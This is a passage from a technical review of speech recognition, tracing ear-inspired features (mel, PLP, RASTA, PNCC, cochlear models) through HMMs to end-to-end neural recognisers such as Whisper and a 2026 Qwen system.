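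If this holds up, the scale does matter, and a scale closer to the ear's own filters does better. One reason to doubt it is that the front ends also had different numbers of filters, from 24 for Bark to 64 for LEAF. Another is that the headline gap between tonal and non-tonal languages compares errors per character with errors per word, though comparisons between front ends within one group of languages avoid this problem.

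The proposed mechanism is also weak. Chauhan and Pundhir calculate that telling tones apart requires a resolution of about 3 Hz at 300 Hz, where their mel filters are 66 Hz apart. But 32 ERB filters over the same range would be a little under 60 Hz apart there, which hardly explains a gain of five points. A tone that falls between two filters also divides its energy between them according to its frequency, so a network can locate it more finely than the spacing suggests. In their experiment, LEAF placed 42 per cent of its filters between 80 and 500 Hz for tonal languages, against 23 per cent for the mel bank. This is hard to reconcile with Anderson's experiment, in which the filters hardly moved.

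The case for mel spacing is weaker outside speech. In the same study, scores for classifying non-Western music by style or mode were 56.7 with mel filters and 65.3 with a constant-Q transform, which spaces its bands like musical notes, twelve to the octave. The constant-Q transform had 84 bands and the mel filters had 40, so some of the gain may come from resolution. In a survey of spectrogram inputs, McLoughlin and colleagues also find that different representations suit different tasks.

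Chauhan and Pundhir did not include linear spacing, and no published experiment seems to have compared large recognisers trained on linear and mel bands but otherwise identical. The evidence for linear spacing comes from speech detection, bird calls and a network trained without labels, all much smaller in scale than Whisper. Sainath's result with 2,000 hours of speech and the shrinking gap in Camargo's experiment both suggest that the choice of spacing would make little difference to a large model, though this is an extrapolation. Testing it would be cheap for the laboratories that could run the experiment.

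## Detailed models of the ear as input to speech recognisers

Mel features borrow one measurement from hearing, the spacing of the filters. In the 1980s Richard Lyon, Stephanie Seneff and Oded Ghitza each tried to give speech recognisers input modelled much more closely on the cochlea and auditory nerve, including the timing of nerve spikes, which mel features discard.

### Three models from the 1980s

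Lyon (1982), in *A Computational Model of Filtering, Detection, and Compression in the Cochlea*, complained that existing methods of speech analysis could handle only simple speech sounds. He expected a model of the cochlea to cope with speech mixed with noise or even other voices, and eventually to do about as well as people.

The first stage of Lyon's model simulates the wave that travels along the basilar membrane. Sound passes through a chain of filters, each representing a short stretch of membrane, from 20,000 Hz at the entrance to about 50 Hz at the far end. Each filter weakens the frequencies near its own and passes on the rest, so by any given place the earlier filters have removed everything higher. A resonator at each place then converts the pressure there into movement of the membrane. The chain needs little computation because every place reuses the output of the filters before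 it. With 64 places, two filters at each, five multiplications per filter and 20,000 samples a second, it needs 12.8 million multiplications a second, which Lyon thought a few chips of the time could handle.

The next stage is a half-wave rectifier, which keeps the positive half of each wave and sets the rest to zero. Physiologists had good evidence that hair cells do much the same. Discarding the negative half also has a practical benefit, because flipping it upwards instead would turn a 100 Hz tone into a signal with 200 equal peaks a second, which would look like a tone of twice the pitch.

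The last stage squeezes the huge range of sound levels into the narrow range of nerve fibres. Lyon rejected the logarithm because it flattens the peaks of a spectrum and makes the quiet gaps noisy. He proposed three adjustable gains in a row, each of which falls as the output approaches a target level. A channel's gain also depends on the output of its neighbours, an idea from lateral inhibition, in which strongly responding sensory neurons damp the neurons around them. For a steady sound, with the target set to 1, each gain settles at 1 − *y*, where *y* is the output. An input *x* therefore gives

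$$y=x\,(1-y)^3$$

The gain control turns an input of 900 into an output of 0.9, and an input of 990,000 into 0.99, so the output rises by 10% when the sound grows by about 61 decibels. This stage is only loosely physiological, since Lyon combined several mechanisms of the middle and inner ear into one calculation. Lyon (1984) simplified the gain control so that each channel affected only its nearest neighbours, and added an explicit model of the hair cell.

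Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, which appear as peaks in the spectrum. Murray Sachs and Eric Young recorded from many auditory nerve fibres in cats and found that firing rates alone do not show the formants clearly, while spike timing preserves them. Seneff's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Pitch and Spectral Analysis of Speech Based on an Auditory Synchrony Model* (1985), turned this finding into an algorithm. Thirty filters between 230 and 2,700 Hz feed a compression stage and a half-wave rectifier, and the output is the probability, from moment to moment, that a nerve fibre will fire.

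A "generalized synchrony detector" then measures how regular that signal is. A channel tuned to frequency *f_c* compares its output with the same output one period earlier, and divides the size of their sum by the size of their difference. For a pure tone of frequency *f* and amplitude *A*, the sum has amplitude 2*A*|cos(π*f*/*f_c*)| and the difference 2*A*|sin(π*f*/*f_c*)|, so the ratio is

$$R=\left|\cot\!\left(\frac{\pi f}{f_c}\right)\right|$$

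The amplitude cancels, so the detector is insensitive to loudness. The ratio is about 16 when the tone is 2 per cent away from the channel's frequency, about 3 at 10 per cent, and 1 at 25 per cent. A plot of the ratio across channels has sharp peaks at the formants.

Seneff had no physiological evidence about what happens to spikes beyond the auditory nerve, so she designed the detector largely around her own idea of what a good speech spectrum should look like. The most original part of the model was therefore an engineering choice. Her later version has 40 channels and two parallel outputs. *Seneff's Joint Synchrony/Mean Rate Auditory Speech Processing*, a description by the Italian research institute ISTC-CNR, explains that the synchrony output brings out formants, while the other output, an ordinary envelope, follows rapid changes such as the start of a consonant.

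Ghitza's model, the ensemble interval histogram, builds a spectrum from timing alone. It records when each channel's output crosses each of a set of level thresholds, which are spaced logarithmically. The time between two crossings gives a frequency, so crossings 2 milliseconds apart count as 500 Hz. The model adds up these counts over all channels and thresholds. A strong component crosses more thresholds and appears in more channels, so it produces a taller peak.

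### How the models performed

Neither Lyon's 1982 paper nor Seneff's thesis had tested a recogniser. According to Stern, other researchers who did generally found that conventional features were sometimes best on clean speech and that auditory models did better in noise. Stern's own group saw the same pattern with reverberation, but also found that conventional methods of handling noise and filtering did as well as the auditory models in bad conditions, or better. Seneff's model also needed about 40 times as many multiplications as standard features and 33 times as many additions. These are a reviewer's general observations rather than a single controlled comparison, but they count against the models on the replacement test. An engineer who replaced the auditory model with standard features and ordinary noise compensation lost no accuracy and saved a great deal of computing.

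Stern's main explanation is that auditory models did not suit the rest of the recogniser. The classifiers of the time assumed that features followed Gaussian distributions, but the outputs of auditory models did not. Seneff's ratio, for example, rises sharply when a tone nears the channel's frequency, and its distribution is far from Gaussian. Hermansky makes the same point and adds that researchers usually tested new features in systems that others had carefully tuned for the old ones, and something nearly always went wrong.

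Hermansky also blames the practice of testing on clean laboratory speech, which conventional features already handled well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Stern's group tested the models in noise and reverberation, and conventional compensation still performed about as well.

His most interesting explanation is that a front end should help the recogniser discard almost everything in the signal, whereas a faithful model of the ear preserves detail. By the estimates he uses, a speech signal carries about 40,000 bits a second and the words in it fewer than 60. Much of the detail an ear model preserves may have nothing to do with speech, since most knowledge of hearing comes from experiments with artificial sounds in quiet laboratories.

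A later experiment by Yu-Hsiang Chiu, which Stern reports, helps to choose between these explanations. Chiu trained a recogniser on clean speech and tested it in white noise with three front ends: a detailed model of the auditory nerve by Xuedong Zhang, Laurel Carney and colleagues; a simple chain of filters, rectifiers and smoothing; and MFCCs. The detailed model tolerated about 15 decibels more noise than MFCCs but needed 250 times as much computation. The simple chain tolerated about 10 decibels more noise than MFCCs and needed twice as much computation.

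By this time recognisers used mixtures of Gaussians, which can fit oddly shaped distributions, and auditory features clearly performed better. This fits Stern's account of the earlier failure. It also fits Hermansky's, because a few simple operations produced two-thirds of the benefit, while modelling the rest of the physiology added 5 decibels and took more than a hundred times the computing. Training only on clean speech also favours any front end that resists noise, and an engineer could have trained on noisy speech instead.

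### Copying the ear's limits

Hermansky's alternative was to discard the same detail that hearing discards. His perceptual linear prediction (PLP) first pools the spectrum into bands on the Bark scale, using filters that, like the ear's, fall off more steeply on one side than the other. It then weights the bands by listeners' sensitivity to each frequency and takes the cube root of the energy, which roughly matches how loudness grows with intensity. Finally, it fits a smooth curve that can have only a few peaks. A fifth-order curve has at most two, so PLP merges formants that lie close together, as listeners seem to do.

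When Hermansky trained a recogniser on one speaker and tested it on others, the fifth-order curve did best, because it blurs the details that differ from one vocal tract to another. It even made a sentence spoken by a mynah bird look more like the same sentence spoken by a person. With plenty of training data, a more detailed twelfth-order curve worked better. The ear's coarse resolution had made up for a lack of examples from other speakers, so it became less useful as those examples were added.

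PLP was a practical success. Hermansky reports that it was the most efficient representation in large evaluations by the US defence research agency DARPA, and Stern wrote in 2011 that the overwhelming majority of recognisers used either PLP or MFCCs. According to Hermansky, the most important step in PLP was the warped frequency axis, which MFCCs also use.

Hermansky's other well-known method, RASTA (short for "relative spectral"), deals with changes of microphone or telephone line. Such a change multiplies the energy *X* at each frequency by a fixed factor *H*, and the logarithm turns this into a constant added to every frame:

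$$\log Y(t,f)=\log H(f)+\log X(t,f)$$

RASTA filters each band's log energy over time, keeping changes at roughly 1 to 12 cycles a second. This removes any constant component and fluctuations too fast to be speech. Most of the variation in speech energy falls between 2 and 8 cycles a second because people produce about four syllables a second. Human hearing is also most sensitive to fluctuations near that rate.

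Stern writes that the ear's emphasis on changes in sound motivated RASTA, but Hermansky, who co-invented it, calls it a purely engineering technique in origin. He and Misha Pavel later showed that it reproduces forward masking, in which a loud sound makes a weaker one harder to hear for about 200 milliseconds afterwards. A simpler method not based on the ear, subtracting each feature's average over the recording, removes the same constant as RASTA.

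Hermansky's group also derived filters from data. They took one-second stretches of energy in a single band from about 30 minutes of telephone speech, labelled each with the speech sound at its centre, and computed which weightings over time best separated the sounds. The resulting filters resembled the original RASTA filter but worked better, and they agreed with recordings from the auditory cortex. Hermansky argues that speech evolved to suit the ear, so the speech signal reflects the properties of hearing and a program can learn them from recordings alone. If he is right, borrowing from the ear and learning from data lead to similar results in speech, and the main value of borrowing is that it needs less data.

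He compared attempts to model the whole ear to Icarus flapping his wings. He argued that modern aviation began when people understood what keeps a bird in the air and stopped copying its movements. In a 2015 lecture, Hermansky said more plainly that designers of speech recognisers should build in what they know for sure and leave the rest to training.

### PNCC

The auditory features with the best record in practice are power-normalised cepstral coefficients (PNCC), which Chanwoo Kim and Stern developed from 2009. Like MFCCs, they start with a Fourier transform of short frames, but they pool the frequencies with gammatone-shaped filters. The next steps measure power over more than one frame, because background noise usually changes more slowly than speech. They estimate and suppress the background level in each band, and imitate masking by weakening sound that closely follows something louder.

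PNCC then replaces the logarithm of each band's power with a power law whose exponent is 1/15. If the power in a band falls from 1 to 0.1, the output falls from 1 to 0.86. If the power falls from a millionth to a ten-millionth, also a factor of ten, the output falls only from 0.40 to 0.34. The logarithm would treat the two falls as equal, so meaningless fluctuations in near-silence would count as much as a real change in a vowel. Kim and Stern chose 1/15 because it best fitted the way firing rate grows with sound level at the start of a sound in a published model of the auditory nerve.

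In Stern's tests with white noise and simulated reverberation, PNCC was substantially more accurate than MFCCs and RASTA-PLP. It also beat two strong conventional methods of noise compensation, one of them a European telecommunications standard, and needed only about 30 per cent more computation than MFCCs. Kim and Stern (2016), in *Power-Normalized Cepstral Coefficients (PNCC) for Robust Speech Recognition*, extended the result to several kinds of noise and found no loss of accuracy on clean speech. None of the complaints about the 1980s models therefore applied to PNCC, which used a handful of approximations to hearing rather than a simulation.

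PNCC's advantage depended partly on the recognisers of its day. In *Optimized Power Normalized Cepstral Coefficients Towards Robust Deep Speaker Verification* (2021), Liu, Sahidullah and Kinnunen used PNCC with deep networks that verify a speaker's identity. They suspected that its noise-suppressing steps were redundant for these networks and might remove differences between voices that the networks could use. Their version drops the longer-term processing and adds a form of channel energy normalisation, the family of methods that includes PCEN.

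### Longer spans of time, and the Tandem method

Conventional features describe 25 milliseconds of sound at a time. The alternative that Hermansky and others pursued grew out of work by Harvey Fletcher, who had studied speech over telephones at Bell Labs in the first half of the twentieth century. Fletcher concluded that listeners decode different frequency bands independently and err only when every band fails, so that the error rates multiply:

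$$P(\text{error})=\prod_i P(\text{error in band } i)$$

A listener who would make errors 30 per cent of the time with one frequency band and 20 per cent with another would make them only 6 per cent of the time with both. Hermansky and colleagues built recognisers based on this idea, with a separate classifier for each of seven bands and a small neural network to combine their outputs. Using only two of the seven bands raised the error from 4 to 7 per cent. The design cut errors by about half on average when noise covered only some of the bands, but it did not help when noise covered them all.

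TRAPS, short for "temporal patterns", extended the idea in 1999. It analyses how the energy in one frequency band changes over about a second, whereas a conventional system analyses all the bands at one moment. It was based on the hypothesis that the ear separates frequencies mainly to find the bands where speech stands out from the noise, and that the brain extracts the message from changes over time within those bands.

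In 2000 Hermansky, Daniel Ellis and Sangita Sharma introduced the Tandem method, in which a neural network uses the features to estimate how likely each speech sound is in each frame. Tandem then adjusts these estimates to suit an ordinary recogniser built from Gaussians and hidden Markov models (statistical models of speech as a sequence of states), which takes them as its input features. This removed the mismatch that Stern blames for the failures of the 1980s, since the network could turn auditory features that were hard for Gaussians to model into ones that were easier.

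The deep recognisers that displaced Gaussians in the decades after 1994 descend more directly from the hybrid recogniser that Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan set out in a book that year than from TRAPS or Tandem. The hybrid used a neural network's probabilities in place of the Gaussians, as most of the deep recognisers later did, and its network already read several frames at once. TRAPS and Tandem also used neural networks while most recognisers relied on Gaussians, and they accustomed engineers to features that a machine had learned. Tandem probably eased the change to deep learning, but deep learning would have had its two main ingredients, neither of which came from the ear, without it.

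### Filters modelled on the auditory cortex

Some neurons in the auditory cortex respond best to a particular pattern across time and frequency, such as a band of energy that rises in pitch at a certain speed. Engineers imitate them with two-dimensional Gabor filters, which are small patches of a wave that they slide over a spectrogram. Depending on its direction, a filter picks out changes over time, ripples across frequency, or diagonal movement such as a gliding formant.

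Nemala, Patil and Elhilali (2012), in *Recognizing the message and the messenger*, used a related scheme that analyses only the shape of the spectrum, at several levels of detail. Training again used only clean speech, and testing covered clean speech and four kinds of noise. Their features did about as well as MFCCs on clean speech and gave an average relative improvement of 38.9 per cent in noise, but took about 75 per cent more processor time. Coarse patterns helped most with recognising speech sounds and finer ones with recognising speakers.

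Whether such an advantage survives deep networks is the crucial test. Castro Martinez, Mallidi and Meyer (2017), in *On the Relevance of Auditory-Based Gabor Features for Deep Learning*, fed 59 Gabor filters to a network with six hidden layers of 2,048 units. They compared the full set with plain mel features and with subsets tuned to slow changes (2.4 and 3.9 a second) and fast ones (15.7 and 25 a second). The Aurora 4 test adds noise to people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, and half its training recordings came from a variety of other microphones. CHiME 3 has people reading into a tablet in places such as cafés and buses, along with simulated versions, and CHiME 2 has short commands in a noisy living room. The table gives word error rates in per cent:

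| Test | Mel | All Gabor | Slow only | Fast only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 4, clean | 3.9 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Aurora 4, noisy | 7.5 | 8.5 | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| Aurora 4, clean, other microphones | 12.3 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 6.3 |
| Aurora 4, noisy, other microphones | 22.2 | 19.2 | 34.6 | 15.4 |
| CHiME 3, simulated | 23.3 | 30.8 | 41.6 | 15.2 |
| CHiME 3, real | 36.0 | 40.1 | 50.8 | 21.0 |
| CHiME 2, speech 9 dB above noise | 4.8 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
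| CHiME 2, equal levels | 12.6 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 10.7 |
| CHiME 2, speech 6 dB below noise | 26.0 | 20.3 | 25.3 | 19.9 |

The full set of filters, which covers the range found in the cortex, gives mixed results and is clearly worse than mel features on CHiME 3. The fast filters give the best result in every row of the table, often by a wide margin. The training data included noisy recordings, so the fast filters do more than protect against unfamiliar noise.

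This result contradicted the prediction from hearing research. Studies of listeners had found that changes between about 4 and 16 a second matter most for understanding speech and that faster ones add little, so Castro Martinez and colleagues had good reason to expect the slow filters to do better. They suggest that the slow filters did worse because they are long and smear the sound over time, while the fast ones are short and also broad enough to admit somewhat slower changes.

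Part of the full set's weakness comes from its size. On Aurora 4, the fast filters alone had an average error rate of 9.66 per cent. Padding their output with zeros, which carry no information, raised it to 10.75. Replacing the zeros with the slow filters' output raised it to 13.10, so the slow filters did more harm than the added inputs alone. A network with more training data might have learned to ignore the extra inputs. The team with the best entry in the CHiME 3 challenge itself used mel features and concentrated on cleaning up the sound before recognition.

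A 2016 study makes it even harder to attribute the gain to imitating the ear. In *DNN-based automatic speech recognition as a model for human phoneme perception*, Exter and Meyer had a deep network and six listeners identify sounds in German nonsense syllables against noise. Gabor features made the network most accurate at most noise levels, but they also made its pattern of successes and failures least like the listeners', with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.89 for mel and PLP features. The difference is modest given so few listeners, but if Gabor features helped because they imitate human hearing, they should have raised the correlation.

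Large recognisers still use the log-mel spectrogram, and no one seems to have published a test of Gabor features or PNCC in a recogniser of Whisper's size. The nearest recent result, Ahadzi's improvement on children's speech, came from a small model. An advantage found in small networks trained on a few thousand sentences may well shrink with scale, as the penalty for Camargo's altered front end did.

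### Lyon's later work

Lyon kept refining his model for decades. The later version, CARFAC (cascade of asymmetric resonators with fast-acting compression), keeps the 1982 chain of filters but builds the compression into it. The output feeds back to change the filters' damping, so a loud sound makes them less sensitive and more broadly tuned. Much of the interest in CARFAC has come from outside speech recognition. *Bio-inspired Audio Processing, Models and Systems*, by Liu, Harris and colleagues, includes a version by Ying Xu and colleagues that runs on a programmable chip. Cochlear filtering also reached mobile phones through noise-suppression chips made by the company Audience.

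In his 2010 paper *Machine Hearing*, Lyon argued that computers should learn to make sense of all kinds of sound, as computer vision had done with all kinds of images. The design he favoured starts with a model of the cochlea, turns its output into a kind of moving picture, extracts features from that picture, and passes them to a trained classifier.

PCEN, which gives each band its own volume control, is the part of Lyon's work that appears most often in learned front ends. Lyon had considered separate controls of this kind in 1982 and judged them inadequate, because each band would push its output to about the same level and flatten the peaks. His remedy was to couple neighbouring bands, an idea he took from lateral inhibition, but PCEN does not include this coupling.

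## Speech recognisers trained on data

By the early 1990s most speech recognisers fed their ear-inspired features, usually MFCCs or PLP, into a hidden Markov model (HMM), a probability model with no connection to hearing. Leonard Baum and colleagues had developed its mathematics in the late 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton. Engineers have since replaced the HMM piece by piece with trained neural networks, and most of the fall in word error rates came from these changes.

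### Finding the likeliest words

James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, read Baum's papers and applied them to speech in the early 1970s. At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek framed the problem in terms of information theory, as Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls. A speaker chooses some words *W*, and speaking and recording turn them into a signal *A*, much as a noisy line garbles a message. The recogniser looks for the words that most probably produced the signal:

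$$\hat W=\arg\max_W P(W\mid A)=\arg\max_W P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

The second step applies Bayes' rule and drops *P(A)*, which is the same for every candidate. *P(A|W)* is the acoustic model, the probability of the sounds given the words. *P(W)* is the language model, the probability that someone would say those words. Suppose a customer asks a shopkeeper for "four candles", and the acoustic model makes the sounds twice as probable given "fork handles" as given "four candles". If the language model makes "four candles" fifty times as probable as "fork handles", the product of the two probabilities is 25 times as large for "four candles".

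The HMM supplies the acoustic model. It represents each word as a chain of states, typically three for each speech sound. In every frame the process either stays in its state or moves to the next, and it emits a set of features from that state's own probability distribution. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the features. One path through the states, *s*, has the probability

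$$P(A,s\mid W)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,p(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where *a_t* is the set of features in frame *t*. A sentence has an astronomical number of possible paths, but the next state depends only on the current one. A program can therefore go through the frames in order and keep only the best path into each state *j*:

$$V_t(j)=p(a_t\mid j)\,\max_i\big[V_{t-1}(i)\,P(j\mid i)\big]$$

Training needs only recordings and their transcripts, so nobody has to mark where one sound ends and the next begins. Baum's algorithm starts with a rough guess at the model, estimates how probable each state is in each frame, recalculates the model from those estimates and repeats. Each round makes the training recordings at least as probable under the model as before.

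IBM estimated the language model by counting. Jelinek recalls that the linguist Stan Petrick promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did, so the group counted how often each word followed each pair of words. Many reasonable triples never occur in the training text, and a probability of zero would make them impossible to recognise. The group therefore blended the frequencies *f* of triples, pairs and single words:

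$$P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)=\lambda_3 f(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)+\lambda_2 f(w_3\mid w_2)+\lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the frequencies of triples, pairs and single words, a three-word sequence that never occurred in the training data still gets a probability of about 0.006 if its last word follows its middle word 2 per cent of the time.

HMMs spread slowly. Rabiner, in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, describes the late-1970s version as incomplete and somewhat ineffective because it could handle only a fixed set of sound labels. Hardly anyone outside Carnegie Mellon and IBM used HMMs until the Institute for Defense Analyses invited outside researchers to a series of lectures in 1980. Bell Labs then helped extend the method to mixtures of Gaussians, and HMMs became the preferred technology by the early 1990s.

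### The contest of the 1970s

The rival approach was to write down what experts knew about speech. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended using six levels of knowledge, from the acoustics of the signal up to the meaning of the sentence. The US defence research agency, now called DARPA, then paid several teams to build systems that could handle about 1,000 words with under 10 per cent semantic error, meaning errors that change what the computer does in response. The final results came in 1976:

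| System | Semantic error (%) | Computing (million instructions per second of speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9 or 26, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| SDC system | 76 | 92 |
| HWIM | 56 | 500 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon, took the same test. The other two had different tasks with less restrictive grammars.

The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton made the contest a famous example in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that search and learning, general methods that exploit ever-cheaper computing, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In his account of the contest, statistical methods based on HMMs did much more computation and beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

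The results fit this account poorly. Harpy's designers hand-wrote its grammar, pronunciations and rules for how words run together, and compiled them into a network of 15,000 nodes. Harpy also needed the least computing of the four. Jelinek lists Harpy among the systems based on templates and hand-written rules. He remembers Baker's system Dragon, which did use HMMs, as clearly the best, but the published comparison of the final systems doesn't include Dragon.

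Hearsay-II had separate expert modules that proposed sounds, words and phrases to one another, and it could discard the right answer early. Harpy and Dragon instead compared the whole utterance with all their knowledge at once. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) treats this joint optimisation as the principle that the successful Carnegie Mellon systems shared, though Baker built Dragon and Raj Reddy led the Carnegie Mellon group, so both had a stake in the story. The HMM later had the advantage because it kept the single search and also learned its parameters from data, so more recordings made a better recogniser.

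Sutton is therefore wrong about the contest but right about the decades that followed. Neither tested hearing science much, because the losing methods drew mostly on linguistics and phonetics.

### Airplanes and the bitter lesson

Jelinek supplied the best-known slogan against imitating people, "airplanes don't flap their wings", which the *New York Times* quoted in 2011. His fuller version appears in *Five speculations (and a divertimento)* (Jelinek, 1996), a comment on an essay by Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan. There he wrote that "Airplanes do not flap wings but have wings nevertheless", and that engineers should of course try to build knowledge of hearing and speech production into their systems. His position is close to Hermansky's remark about Icarus.

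His work on grammar shows how he thought knowledge should enter a recogniser. The IBM group was dissatisfied with counting three-word sequences and sure that grammar would help, so it paid for a large collection of hand-parsed English sentences. A program could then use the structure people had supplied and learn the probabilities from the data.

Sutton goes further and calls such efforts a colossal waste of researchers' time in the long run. However, he objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects or speech sounds. He wants engineers to build in only general methods that let a system discover these for itself. A learning algorithm copied from the brain would be such a method, so his argument counts against copying what the auditory system contains but leaves open whether to copy how the brain learns.

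Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful image networks depend on convolution, which people designed so that a network need not learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Mel filters are a similar human design within trained speech systems, though the evidence on front ends suggests that large recognisers hardly depend on them.

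In 2005, Dusan and Rabiner's *On Integrating Insights from Human Speech Perception into Automatic Speech Recognition* described a field still divided between people who expected more data to close the gap with listeners and people who wanted new ideas from human perception. Dusan and Rabiner leaned towards the second view. They suggested that recognisers might cope badly with noise because they lacked the auditory system's top-down connections, through which higher stages of processing adjust lower ones. They also noted that the auditory system spreads sound over more and more neurons, from about 30,000 nerve fibres to 100 million cells in the auditory cortex, while recognisers reduced it to 10 to 20 numbers.

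Their second observation has held up. Modern networks do expand the signal into large internal representations, although engineers did this because it lowered error rates. The first observation has not held up, since Whisper's encoder receives no feedback from its decoder, yet Whisper recognises speech in noise far better than any system of 2005.

### Neural networks inside the Markov model

The largest single change to the HMM came when neural networks replaced the Gaussians. The HMM needs *p(a|s)*, the probability of the features given a state, while a network trained to classify frames produces *P(s|a)*, the probability of each state given the features. Bayes' rule converts one to the other:

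$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid a)\,p(a)}{P(s)}$$

The term *p(a)* is the same for every state, so the recogniser can ignore it and divide the network's output for each state by how common that state is. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.3 and part of a *t* 0.1, but silence fills 20 per cent of all frames and that part of the *t* only 1 per cent, silence scores 1.5 and the *t* scores 10.

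Bourlard and Morgan had used the same conversion in the hybrid recognisers of the early 1990s. The newer networks had more layers and many more outputs. Microsoft's network for telephone speech had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and distinguished 9,304 states, where the earlier hybrids had usually distinguished a few dozen speech sounds. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM pooled their results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*:

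| Task | Training speech (hours) | Gaussians, error (%) | Network, error (%) | Gaussians with more data, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations, test 1 | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Telephone conversations, test 2 | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | – |
| Bing voice search (sentence errors) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | – | 12.3 | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
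| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | – |

On telephone conversations, the network made about a third fewer errors than the older method, which needed more than six times as much training speech to match it. On broadcast news, with 50 hours of training speech, the network lowered the error rate by only 1.3 percentage points. The telephone result is about as clean a test of replacing the older method as the history of speech recognition offers, because both systems were trained on the same data and used an HMM for the search.

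### Training the whole recogniser at once

The 2012 systems still needed a pronunciation dictionary, a list of states, a separate language model and an older recogniser to label the training frames. End-to-end training replaces these with one network that turns sound directly into text. The main difficulty is that a transcript doesn't show when each letter occurs in the recording.

Alex Graves and colleagues had published one solution in 2006, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every frame the network outputs a probability for each letter and for a "blank". A rule turns a sequence of frame labels *π* into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks. The probability of a transcript *y* is the sum over all the sequences that reduce to it:

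$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\,\to\,y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\pi_t\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the sound. If two frames each have a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for blank, three sequences reduce to "a": "a" twice, "a" then blank, and blank then "a". Their probabilities add up to 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. Training raises this sum for the correct transcript, so the network learns an alignment without being given one.

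The other solution is an encoder and decoder joined by attention. For each piece of text the decoder forms a query *q*, compares it with the encoder's vector *h_t* for every moment of sound, and takes a weighted average *c*:

$$c=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_t/\sqrt d)}{\sum_u\exp(q\cdot h_u/\sqrt d)}$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The weights *α* are largest for the moments most relevant to the next word. An early version from Google, *Listen, Attend and Spell*, had a word error rate of 10.3 per cent on voice search even with help from a language model, against 8.0 for the company's best HMM system. In 2018 another Google team trained an improved version on 12,500 hours of speech and reached 5.6 per cent, while the best conventional system managed 6.7. Replacing the hand-designed parts paid off only after several years of refinement, with a great deal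 of speech.

Transcribed speech is expensive, and self-supervised pretraining reduces the need for it. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) hides stretches of a recording and trains a network to pick out the missing piece from a set of alternatives. After pretraining on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, it reached a word error rate of 4.8 per cent on clean audiobooks with ten minutes of transcribed speech. The approach has been most useful where transcripts are scarce, and one of Meta's systems uses it to cover more than 1,600 languages.

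### What more data and larger models bought

OpenAI took the opposite route with Whisper in 2022 and trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already came with transcripts, many of them imperfect. Its team also trained medium-sized versions on parts of the collection:

| Training speech (hours) | English WER (%) | Multilingual WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 |
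| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The first doubling of the data cut the English error rate by 11 points, and the last step, a 12.5-fold increase, cut it by one point. Error rates for other languages, which had much less speech in the collection, were still falling quickly.

Increasing model size also helped. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's speech team, enlarging Whisper from 38 million parameters to 1.5 billion cut its multilingual word error rate by more than 40 points. The gain is much smaller on easy English. Camargo measured about five and a half points on clean audiobooks, which is still more than any of the models lost with his altered front end.

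Alibaba's recogniser, Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, shows how far the approach had gone by September 2026. It transcribes 30 languages and 16 varieties of Chinese dialect. Its audio encoder goes through two stages of training before it joins the rest of the system. In the first stage, it learns to predict codes for hidden stretches of untranscribed speech. A fixed random calculation derives these codes from the sound, and nobody chose them to reflect hearing. In the second stage, it learns from transcripts, some of which came from older recognisers, including Whisper.

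The team initialised the encoder with compatible layers from Qwen3, a model trained on text. They changed the layers' attention so that the encoder could use later as well as earlier sound when processing each moment, and trained a new acoustic front end. Elsewhere in the report the team describes the encoder as unchanged from the previous generation, so this starting point may not be new to the 2026 model. Either way, the layers that process speech first learned to predict written words, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good machine hearing needs machinery specific to hearing.

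The encoder in Qwen's recogniser passes its output to a decoder that is a large language model. The team trained the combined system on about 20 million hours of multilingual audio, keeping the encoder's weights fixed, and then refined it on about 1 million hours of better data. It then used supervised training for transcription and reinforcement learning on difficult cases. The team attributes the field's recent progress to more data, larger models and language models. Twenty million hours is roughly 270 times what a person would hear in 20 years of listening for ten hours a day.

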